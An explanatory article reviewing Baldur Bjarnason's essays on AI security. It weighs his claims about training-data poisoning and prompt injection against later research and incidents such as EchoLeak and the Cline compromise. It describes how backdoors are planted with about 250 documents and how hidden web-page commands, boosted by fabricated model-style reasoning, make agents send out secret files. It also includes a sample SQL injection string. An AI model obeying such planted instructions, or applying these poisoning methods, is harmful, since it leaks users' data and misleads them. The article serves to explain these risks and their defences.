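# Baldur Bjarnason on the security risks of generative AI: prompt injection and training-data poisoning

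## Baldur Bjarnason and his writing on the security of language models

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and writer who self-published *The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), a book on the risks to businesses of adopting generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn how to continue a text from very large amounts of text. In a series of essays that began in May 2023, Bjarnason argued that outsiders can tamper with these models. An attacker can plant material in the text a model learns from (data poisoning) or hide instructions in the text it processes when in use (prompt injection). He concluded that companies should not connect language models to other services or give outside users access to them.

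### Background and method

Bjarnason lives in Hveragerði, a small town in southern Iceland, and has been a web developer for more than 25 years. He has a PhD but no formal education in computer science, and calls himself an independent scholar and journalist on the sales page for his book, *The Intelligence Illusion*. In the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, he recalls that around 1999 he chose the web over his family's work in television, radio and publishing, and went to Britain to study interactive media. Since then he has mostly worked on technical problems in publishing and education, often for non-profit organisations funded by research grants.

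His interest in generative models began with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. He was already looking into machine learning for another project and had some hope that it might help find bugs. He wanted to know whether GitHub had solved the problems he knew of. By his own account, he came away horrified and wrote most of the book in about two months.

Bjarnason reviews literature for people who will not read it themselves. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion* (2023), he describes going through hundreds of academic papers, as well as old books, user forums, interviews and conference talks. In a January 2024 retrospective, *The Intelligence Illusion: stepping into a pile of 'AI'*, he recalled that a volunteer editor kept challenging any claim that lacked a reference. His parents read the manuscript, and he quizzed them afterwards to make sure a layperson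 could follow it.

Bjarnason runs no security experiments of his own, so the reliability of his security claims depends on the studies he cites and how accurately he interprets them. His interpretations are not always easy to check. In his essay on ChatGPT, he lists twelve papers on poisoning by title, then describes in one paragraph what such attacks can do, without saying which paper supports which claim. He honestly hedges these claims with repeated uses of "seem", but a reader who wants to know how many planted documents an attack needed, or in what kind of model, has to go to the papers.

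Bjarnason is fairly open about where his competence ends. Soon after the book came out, the *New York Times* quoted him, which he calls a misfortune because, in his view, the article played down how critical he was and passed over the women and people of colour who led the discussion. For some weeks he answered journalists with an apology and a list of people with "much deeper expertise" than his, among them the linguist Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation. Most of the journalists never wrote back. The people on his list are critics of AI in general; on prompt injection he defers to the programmer Simon Willison and links to six of Willison's posts. In the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media* he claims authority on business use but not on ethics or the environment.

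He also has a book to sell, and the essays usually end with an advertisement for it. It is not much of a business, though. He wrote in the retrospective that there seems to be no market for a consultancy whose only message is to wait three years and look again.

### The writings in order

The first security essays came out within a month of the book.

- 28 April 2023: *The Intelligence Illusion*, first edition, with the subtitle "a practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI".
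- By 8 May 2023: *The poisoning of ChatGPT*, in his newsletter Out of the Software Crisis, on planted training data and the spammers who have reason to plant it.
- 15 May 2023: *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, which applies the argument to Google's chatbot of the time.
- 22 May 2023: *Prompts are unsafe, and that means language models are not fit for purpose*, on why developers cannot keep their instructions apart from a user's text.
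- 24 May 2023: *Generative AI: What You Need To Know*, 15 cards that condense the book for non-technical readers, now free of charge. Buyers of the book had been getting them since the middle of the month.
- Second half of 2024: *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, a forecast that companies would automate the manipulation of chatbots' answers.
- Late November 2024: the second edition of the book, 40% longer, now with the subtitle "Why generative models are bad for business". A hardcover followed about a year later.
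- 2025: *Poisoning for propaganda*, on vendors and governments that might poison models deliberately.
- Early 2026: *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, a reply to a reader of the book.

The new subtitle reflects a change of mind, or at least of tone. Bjarnason explained on Mastodon that the risks had stayed the same since he began the first edition, but that what little optimism it contained had proved "completely unwarranted". In the 2026 reply, however, he says that his views on the technology are roughly the same and that only his opinion of the software industry has hardened. This is true of his views on the risks, but harder to reconcile with the afterword of the first edition, where he wrote that he had never seen such a gap between a technology's potential and his trust in its makers. His security claims have hardly changed since May 2023, so they can be tested against the evidence of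 the following three years.

### Early reception

On 25 May 2023, the American cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier linked to Bjarnason's essay on ChatGPT in a blog post, *On the Poisoning of LLMs* (Schneier, 2023). He called it an "interesting essay" and quoted three paragraphs, in which Bjarnason argues that attackers could have been poisoning ChatGPT for months, that nobody outside its maker, OpenAI, could tell, and that once OpenAI updated its training data, the public would have only the company's word that the new data was clean. Schneier added no assessment of his own, so the post gave Bjarnason readers and some standing but not expert confirmation of his claims.

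Few of the 37 comments under the post dealt with the research. Several readers worried instead that models would soon learn from other models' output. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, wrote that poisoning was still "inaccurate and resource intensive" and that attackers would in time skip it and alter a model's internals directly. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology on his own site, quoted the Google Bard essay's claim that securing a large model's training data is probably mathematically impossible.

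The book made at least three lists of the best books of 2023 and then sold a few copies a month. One early reader, whom Bjarnason quotes in *Praise for my ebooks* (2023), found it "neither pro- nor anti-AI", a description that would not fit the second edition. Bjarnason says managers did not read the book as he had hoped. He compares them to people who are given a report on the dangers of lead paint and notice only that the paint is five per cent cheaper.

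### Security and the talk of doomsday

Bjarnason counts insecurity among the harms that generative AI already causes. He writes in a chapter of the book that the dangers of these systems "don't even require any further advancement in AI". Some come from abuse, and others from using the systems for tasks they can't handle. In the same passage, he is suspicious of people in the industry who warn that their product may be too good to be safe, and compares them to a carmaker who promotes a car as too powerful for the streets. He borrows the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's boasts and then predicts catastrophe from them.

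On 8 May 2023, in *Poisonings, Corporations, and other links*, Bjarnason divided the debate about AI into three camps. The first regards the models as godlike, with either hope or fear, and he places its beliefs "somewhere between science-fiction and superstition". The second mainly fears what individuals and small groups will do with the models, and he considers it wilfully ignorant about power. He puts himself in the third, which sees corporations as the threat and AI as merely their newest tool for weakening workers and getting round regulation.

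His security writing does not fit this scheme very well, because a spammer who poisons a model is the sort of small outside actor he tells others not to worry about. Bjarnason deals with this by blaming the vendors, who keep their methods secret and ship products they have not secured. The difficulty does not arise in *Poisoning for propaganda*, where the likely poisoners are the vendors themselves and the governments they want to please.

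The "criti-hype" argument is incomplete as an argument about catastrophic risk. It gives a reason to discount a company's warning as evidence, since the warning also advertises the company's product. But it cannot show that the warning is false, and it has little force against people who give the same warning and have no product to sell. Bjarnason's security essays don't depend on this argument or on his low opinion of what the models can do. A support assistant that otherwise made no mistakes could still act on an instruction that a stranger had planted, and the more it was able to do, the more damage would result.

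### Two points of entry

In the essay on prompts, Bjarnason mentions a couple of Icelandic web shops that for over a decade left open a security hole that would have let visitors send commands to their databases. He thinks the shops were lucky and that companies installing language models are now relying on the same luck. Suppose, for example, that a shop installs a support assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions and looks up their orders.

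The shop is unlikely to build the language model itself. It rents one from a vendor, who has trained it on a huge collection of text (the training data), much of it from the open web. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the next prediction a little better. The influence of the pages is spread over billions of these numbers, so nobody can simply look up one bad page in the finished model and delete it.

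The next step is fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples to shape the model's behaviour. The vendor does this to turn a program that continues text into one that answers politely, and the shop might do it again with old help-desk conversations. On the card about poisoning, Bjarnason points out that most vendors have in the past fine-tuned their models on what users typed. A customer's message can therefore become training data.

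A customer asks whether they can return a kettle they ordered last week. The shop's software puts together a prompt, which is all the text the model receives for this answer. It contains the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question, the order record, and perhaps the returns policy and some reviews of the kettle. Retrieval means fetching such pages or documents at the time of answering and adding them to the prompt. The model processes the whole prompt as one continuous text and produces a reply, and its weights don't change.

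A rival manufacturer that wants the assistant to speak badly of that kettle could publish many web pages that mention the brand alongside fires and recalls, then wait for a vendor to collect them as training data. If this works, the bias is stored in the model's weights. It appears in every shop that rents the model and persists after the pages have been removed from the web. The manufacturer could instead post a review on the shop's own site containing an instruction for the assistant to tell customers that the kettle has been recalled. The review has no effect on the assistant until somebody asks about the kettle and the software fetches it. From then on, the false recall may appear in answers for as long as the review stays up.

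A customer can also type an instruction directly into the chat, such as a request to show someone else's orders. Bjarnason reports that the industry calls this jailbreaking, though many people reserve that word for users' attempts to make a model break its maker's rules. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) treats both as prompt injection, and compares the model to a drive-through employee who hands over the contents of the cash drawer because a customer included the request in a food order.

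The attackers Bjarnason has most in mind are practitioners of black-hat search engine optimisation (SEO), who use deception to make pages rank high in search results. His example is the keywords tag, a line in a web page's code that visitors never saw. The search engine AltaVista began using it in 1996 to judge what a page was about. Site owners filled the tag with popular but irrelevant words, the search results filled with junk, and AltaVista stopped using the tag in 2002. Bjarnason expects the same people to manipulate language models. A shopping page they write may appear in a prompt and later in a model's training data.

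The two are easy to confuse. In early February 2026 a technology journalist claimed on his own site that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that did not exist, and within about a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim as fact. Schneier tells the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the title hardly fits it. The chatbots cited the page, and they must have fetched it while they were answering, because nobody trains and releases a large model in a day.

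The two attacks need different remedies. The shop can do very little about poisoned training data except choose its vendor carefully. The vendor has to check sources before training, test the finished model for odd behaviour around particular words, and retrain it if it finds any. The shop can do a good deal about the planted review. It can delete the review, which keeps it from affecting the next answer. It can also stop the assistant from fetching text written by strangers, let it open only the logged-in customer's orders, and have an employee approve refunds. These measures would not remove a slant from the model's weights, and even the most careful vendor cannot control what a shop puts into its prompts.

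Bjarnason does not always keep training-data poisoning and prompt injection separate. In the poisoning essay he writes of getting a system to "index" a few hundred pages, which is how a search engine works, not how a model trains. In *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* he treats an attack that works through a product page in the prompt as a continuation of his writing on poisoning. The two attacks share the same incentive and likely culprits, but a study of one is not evidence about how well the other works.

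## Poisoned training data

Bjarnason never lays out his case about training data step by step, but the essays on ChatGPT and Bard come down to six claims:

1. A few hundred planted documents are enough to affect a model, and perhaps a few dozen.
2. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model.
3. The attacker can change how the model treats a chosen keyword, even if the planted documents never mention it.
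4. Vendors who fine-tune their models on users' prompts give attackers a second way in.
5. Spammers have a strong motive to try.
6. Vendors can't reliably filter out the planted documents, so only old training data is safe.

In the Bard essay, Bjarnason argues that language models repeat AltaVista's mistake with the keywords tag by letting whoever writes the pages shape the result. Google's search engine had avoided this mistake from the start. OpenAI had at least limited the danger by training ChatGPT on text from 2021 or earlier. Google had trained Bard on text up to February 2023, and Bjarnason accuses the company of putting freshness before integrity for the sake of its share price.

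The comparison fits the motive better than the mechanics. A site owner who stuffed the keywords tag could search AltaVista, see where the page ranked and try again. Someone who plants text for a language model has to wait for the vendor's next round of training and can't tell whether the vendor collected the pages. The comparison also understates the problem for language models, because AltaVista could drop the tag but a vendor can't stop training on text.

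### A hundred examples

Bjarnason's figure of about a hundred documents comes from a fine-tuning experiment. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used ten sets of about 500 examples each, which trained the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They added negative texts about James Bond, labelled "positive", to five of the sets. James Bond stood in for any name an attacker might choose.

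The researchers then gave the model negative texts about James Bond from thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. With 100 planted examples, the version with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not suffer. Although 100 examples is a small number, they made up 2% of the roughly 5,000 used for fine-tuning, which is not a small share.

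The researchers had no access to the weights of the model they attacked and used a similar model to help choose their examples, so the claim about inside knowledge holds here. When they planted only correctly labeled examples, which a human checker would pass, the error rate was still 55.6%. That result is the better guide to the risk from users' prompts, since a chatbot user controls the question but not the answer the vendor pairs with it.

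Bjarnason reports, as the paper's abstract does, that larger models were more vulnerable. In the James Bond test, the error rate more than doubled between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, then levelled off. But in another test, where Wan and colleagues tried to ruin the model's answers to any task that mentioned the name, the smallest model lost an average of 36.9 points and the largest lost only 25.0.

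He also overstates how hopeless the researchers found the defence. They tried two methods and called both "reasonably effective". The first was to remove the examples that the model had most trouble learning. Removing 6.3% of the training data eliminated half the poison, and retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2%, which might still be enough for a spammer, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. The second was to stop training after two rounds instead of ten, which cut the error rate to 21.4% and reduced accuracy by 4.5%.

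Wallace, Zhao and colleagues had already hidden the keyword in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). They planted 50 examples that never mention James Bond, and a model that judges sentiment then frequently rated texts about him as positive. They also got a translation model to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". But Wan and colleagues, who included Wallace, judged that this kind of method takes too much computation for models of more than 10 billion parameters. Their own method favours examples that repeat the name many times. Bjarnason describes an attacker who needs few documents, no inside knowledge and no mention of the keyword, which combines the advantages of two different attacks.

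A spammer doesn't need to conceal the poison, because pages that praise a brand by name look like much of the web. Concealment matters more when a vendor tries to filter the data, because searching for the keyword won't find concealed poison.

Bjarnason goes furthest beyond his sources when he asks whether a few hundred pages might hijack an entire search keyword. Wan and colleagues made a model pick the wrong label, or reduced its answers to a character or two. A spammer needs the model to recommend a particular product fluently, and has to achieve this with web pages that compete with everything else written about that kind of product. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), which appeared a month after the essays, described a test closer to spam, using chatbots that answer open-ended questions. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), planted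 examples that mentioned chosen content led such models to include it in their answers. This test still involved fine-tuning, where the data sets are small compared with the text of the open web.

### What sixty dollars buys

Bjarnason adds in *Poisoning*, the card that condenses the argument, that an attack may cost as little as $60. This is the price of getting into a training set of images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied large collections of captioned images. Such a collection is usually a list of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses it downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on lapsed domains, which an attacker can buy and use to serve different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

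The researchers bought a few domains to count the downloads, but did not poison any data that others would use. They replaced 1,000 of the images on their own machines and trained a model on the altered data. The model misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Their other attack matters more for language models. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, and its software copies them in a predictable order. If a vandal edits an article just before it is copied, the edit is included even if a volunteer undoes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, though they expected blocks and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Wikipedia makes up 1.5% of the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, so poisoned articles could make up roughly 0.1% of the collection.

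The same research undermines the claim that only old data is safe. Images at lapsed domains made up 6.48% of a collection from 2010 but 0.14% of one from 2023. When a vendor downloads from an old list of addresses, it gets whatever is there today. A cut-off date therefore protects a vendor only if it has kept its own copy of the text from before the attack. Bjarnason made much the same point in 2025, warning that some developers store only addresses and fetch the documents again each time.

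Six of the image collections have since added digital fingerprints, so that software can reject any image that has changed. This check can exclude much of a collection. In one collection of 3.3 million images, only 1.1 million still matched their originals five years later.

### The impossibility argument

Bjarnason claims that securing the training data of a large model is probably mathematically impossible. His source is *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022). He says that Google tried to censor the paper and that El-Mhamdi, who worked there, eventually left over it.

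The argument starts from the fact that training involves a great deal of averaging. A program works out how each person's data would adjust the model, then takes the average. If some of those people are malicious, it needs the average of the honest ones without knowing who they are. Suppose that N people contribute, that f of them are malicious, and that each contribution is a list of numbers (a vector) of length at most Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error as low as

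f²Δ² / 2(N − f)²

In the proof, f of the contributions point one way and the rest point the other. The minority may come from the attackers, or it may come from honest people with unusual views while the attackers are among the majority. The data are identical in both cases but the right answers differ, so any method must give a wrong answer in at least one of them.

The error depends on Δ, which is large when honest people write very different things. For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the paper estimates that nobody could guarantee a squared error below about a million. Training could be secure if everybody's data were alike and most contributors were honest.

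This result is weaker than "impossible to filter". It concerns a program that can't distinguish honest contributors from malicious ones, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose certifying who the contributors are as one remedy. They claim that making a model secure will make it less accurate. They also argue, but don't prove, that training a large language model securely is at least as hard as computing a secure average.

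The theorem also doesn't fit Bjarnason's spammer very well. The minimum error shrinks with the square of the attackers' share. With one malicious contributor in a million, the trillion-parameter example gives a squared error of about one instead of about a million. The theorem matters when attackers supply a fair portion of the data, as a state with many fake accounts might, but it matters very little when somebody supplies a hundred documents. Bjarnason needs other evidence that a vendor can't keep those hundred documents out.

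### Tests since 2023

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it.

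The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as some earlier work supposed, that would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This supports Bjarnason's claim about small numbers well, and is much better evidence than he had in 2023. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where adding up to 100,000 clean examples made little difference. But gibberish is useless to a spammer, and an arbitrary trigger phrase is easier to take over than a brand name that people have already written plenty about online. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor, their term for this kind of hidden behaviour, would outlast later fine-tuning.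 In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly fills this gap. It reports that backdoors introduced during pretraining survived later training on clean data. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, more than 600 times the share for Souly's largest model.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a small model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contain no German, and the copy still answered in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and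 never if it didn't.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model has no reason to connect the German with the name. The ordinary lists supply the contrast. They offer a simple formula for L, the proportion of the hidden trait that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the influence of the model's earlier behaviour. With their illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

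A vendor who tests a suspect batch of data by itself could therefore pass it as harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data. This is more useful evidence for Bjarnason's pessimism about filtering than the impossibility theorem is. However, Clarke and colleagues worked almost entirely with fine-tuning, on two small language models, and used a lot of poison (5,000 of 105,000 examples, or nearly 5%). The attack needed at least about 500 poisoned examples. It also failed completely when they removed the names from the examples, so in this case an attacker could hide the behaviour but not the trigger.

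Defences have improved as well. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes a method that rewrites training examples before fine-tuning. It improved safety against backdoors by 58.8% on average but made the whole process take 38.5% longer. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a training method that neutralises backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Neither method guarantees protection, and according to the subtitle of *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning "can survive data-level defences". Filtering looks possible, but slow and incomplete enough to be a problem for vendors.

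### Has anyone done it for spam?

In 2023 Bjarnason thought it entirely possible that bad actors had been poisoning ChatGPT for months. Carlini and colleagues had looked for a real attack on a training set of this size but knew of none. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The one they found belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement, so spam had got into the training data, apparently by accident.

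Later studies such as those of Souly and Clarke don't settle whether poisoning happens outside research, because the researchers planted the poison themselves. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence, since vendors keep their training data secret and a successful spammer would be unlikely to reveal it. Spammers may also prefer to manipulate the pages a chatbot fetches as it answers, which is easier. By 2025, though, Bjarnason's wording had changed from "entirely possible" to "entirely likely", but the later claim was about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He didn't name any model that had been compromised.

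### Poisoning for propaganda

In the 2025 essay, Bjarnason begins with an example of crude censorship. Programmers had complained that GitHub Copilot stopped working on code that contained words such as "gender". Such a block is easy to notice, so he expects propagandists to prefer poisoning, which could make a model speak badly of a group whenever its name comes up. The vendor could then blame bias in the data, and nobody could prove otherwise without seeing it. He sees no meaningful limit to how many words a vendor could target this way. Clarke and colleagues got one small model to learn five backdoors at once, which gives this view limited support.

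Bjarnason thinks open-weight models don't solve the problem, because most businesses will use them through someone else's service and outsiders can't vouch for their training data either. This is reasonable, but a business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines at least knows that nobody will change it overnight. Any poison already in the weights would still be there.

The essay treats three things as one danger, though they need different evidence. One is poisoning in the ordinary sense, where outsiders plant text to sway a model. Their intention is better documented than the effect. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi writes that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. But a chatbot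 that repeats such a claim may have fetched the page, as happened with the hot-dog championship, rather than learned the claim in training.

State media can also influence a model without anyone planning it. Hendrix reports on six studies published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers found that text scripted by China's Publicity Department was common in open training collections, and that commercial models could reproduce its distinctive phrases. GPT-3.5 gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The more tightly a government controlled the media, the more favourable the models' answers about it were in that language.

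The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but the memorised phrases are hard to explain except by the training data. The researchers suspect that the slant is a by-product of training rather than deliberate manipulation, although they worry that states will now see an opportunity. If a model can become biased without deliberate poisoning, its bias doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it. This strengthens Bjarnason's argument about deniability but also makes his suspicions harder to confirm.

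A vendor that slants its own model isn't poisoning it in the usual sense, since the vendor already controls the training data, the fine-tuning and the standing instructions. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports how four models rated world leaders and countries. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did. Its written reasoning mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, which looks very much like an instruction from its maker. Yet it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was highly positive about Volodymyr Zelenskyy when Musk was not. Bjarnason warns that these companies have an "ideology" dial within reach, but if they do, these results suggest they had not turned it very far.

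He also says that nobody can easily test for manipulated sentiment, which is half right. The researchers detected a slant by asking each model their questions more than a thousand times and comparing the answers across models and languages. But they could not tell from the ratings alone whether the slant came from the training data or from a rule the vendor had added.

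## Prompt injection and manipulated search answers

Clean training data would not prevent the problem Bjarnason describes in his essay on prompts, published in his newsletter, Out of the Software Crisis. Safe software, he writes, keeps the commands that control a program separate from the data it processes. A language model has only one input, so it receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as a single text. Developers usually tell the model to ignore commands in the user's part, but that warning is just more text, and a determined user can look for words that override it. Bjarnason concludes that prompts are "wholly insecure" and that language models don't belong in public-facing products until the industry finds a new way to control them.

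His main comparison is with SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the customer's name, and a careless programmer pastes whatever the visitor types straight into the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Anna'`

A visitor who types `Anna' OR 'a'='a` turns this into a different command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Anna' OR 'a'='a'`

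The extra quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", it returns everybody's orders. The remedy is a bound parameter:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = :name`

The database works out the structure of this command while `:name` is still an empty slot, and the program supplies the name separately. The database can then only search for a customer whose name exactly matches what the visitor typed, and it finds nobody called `Anna' OR 'a'='a`.

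A prompt has no such slot. The shop can ask the model to find orders for the customer whose name appears between two dotted lines, and to treat that text only as a name. But the model receives the request, the lines and the name as one sequence of tokens, and nothing fixes the request's meaning before the name arrives. The model will probably do what the shop wants, but a bound parameter works every time.

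Simon Willison had made much the same argument eight months earlier, and Bjarnason credits him with documenting the problem. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. He thought protection against 99% of attacks would not be enough, because somebody would eventually find one that worked. He also pointed out that a developer who has tested a prompt thoroughly has to test it all over again whenever the vendor updates the model.

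### Instructions from strangers

Bjarnason mostly imagines the attacker as a hostile customer. In 2023 he joked about customer service bots that would let users fix their own problems with full access to a company's systems. Willison reports that something very similar happened at Meta in 2026, when hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking the company's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, since the hackers simply asked and the chatbot could do it. Ordinary access controls, such as letting a chatbot open only the logged-in customer's orders, prevent most attacks of this kind.

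Access controls help much less when the instruction comes from a third party. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) called this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The planted review of the kettle is an example. The user is the victim, and the assistant acts with the user's own valid permissions. In one test, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions on it that the user could not see. Greshake and colleagues also expected injections that would spread from one user's email to the next, persist in an assistant's memory or insert hidden advertisements into search answers.

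Bjarnason linked to this paper, under an earlier title, in March 2023, so it is odd that his May essay says so little about it. He warns that plugins will extend an attacker's reach into other services, but doesn't explain that the attacker never has to use the product. Greshake had already reached Bjarnason's conclusion in March, writing in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that language models would be unsafe until somebody learned how to mitigate injections.

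The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how an outsider could have stolen confidential information by sending a single email, without the employee clicking on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could fetch the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions, which were disguised as business text, and write an answer that made the employee's software send information out. The attack got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and two further barriers. A login check would not have stopped it, because Copilot was authorized to read those documents.

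Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, a month before it became public, and knew of no attack that had used it. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a major product was vulnerable, but not that anyone was harmed.

An attacker exploited a similar weakness in Cline, a programming tool, in early 2026. Its developers had let an AI agent with wide permissions read bug reports that anyone could submit. According to Willison, a researcher warned them that this could expose the credentials for publishing new versions, but they were slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version. The altered version only installed another program, but the attacker could have done much worse.

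### Limiting the damage

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it may lead programmers to expect an equally good remedy. In a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as bound parameters fixed SQL injection.

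This criticism hardly applies to Bjarnason, who uses SQL to show what goes wrong when software mixes commands and data and doesn't promise a similar fix. If anything, it supports his pessimism. But the comparison also makes prompt injection seem more reliable than it is. The SQL command in the example above returns everybody's orders every time, while a model may follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next time.

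David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email should have no more access to the company's systems than the stranger has. Ordinary program code has to enforce the limit, because an injected instruction could make the model ignore it. David C names CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major proposals for preventing prompt injection through a system's design.

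Such restrictions make an assistant less useful. Under the privilege rule, an assistant could summarise a supplier's email but couldn't use the invoice in it to prepare a payment, even if the employee wanted it to. The developer might let ordinary code copy the amount into a form for the employee to check, but would have to write such code for every task.

OpenAI made a similar trade-off in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the web requests ChatGPT can make, so attackers have fewer ways to get private data out. The company's head of security said it wasn't meant for everyone because it sacrifices some functions. A hidden instruction can still distort an answer in this mode. Willison welcomes the setting, but infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer strong protection against a determined data thief.

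### How often attacks succeed

Models have become much harder to attack since 2023. Willison describes a public challenge in which 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic. The agent ran in auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action before it runs. All 720 attacks on three Claude models failed.

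If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by 720). But at 0.4% per attempt, an attacker who sent 500 malicious messages would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also invent methods that the test didn't include. In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent ran a harmful file without detecting that its own program would load it. This wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent didn't follow hidden instructions.

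Asking a person to approve each action may be less safe than using Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and at one point replaced a routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

Vendors have also tried to give prompts something like SQL's slot for data. They tag each part of the prompt as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or text from an outside source, and train the model to use outside text as information but not to obey it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these tags.

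They wrapped the same passages of web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag had been used. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. The researchers then marked real users' messages as outside text. In all four models they examined, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the messages came from a user, which means the way the text was written had more effect than its label.

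An attacker can exploit this by imitating the right style. Ye and colleagues gave agents access to a file of secrets and asked them to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send the file out. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on one. When the researchers added fabricated reasoning in the style of the model's own, the command worked in 56–70% of attempts. In a related test with chatbots, rewording the fabricated reasoning while keeping its meaning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

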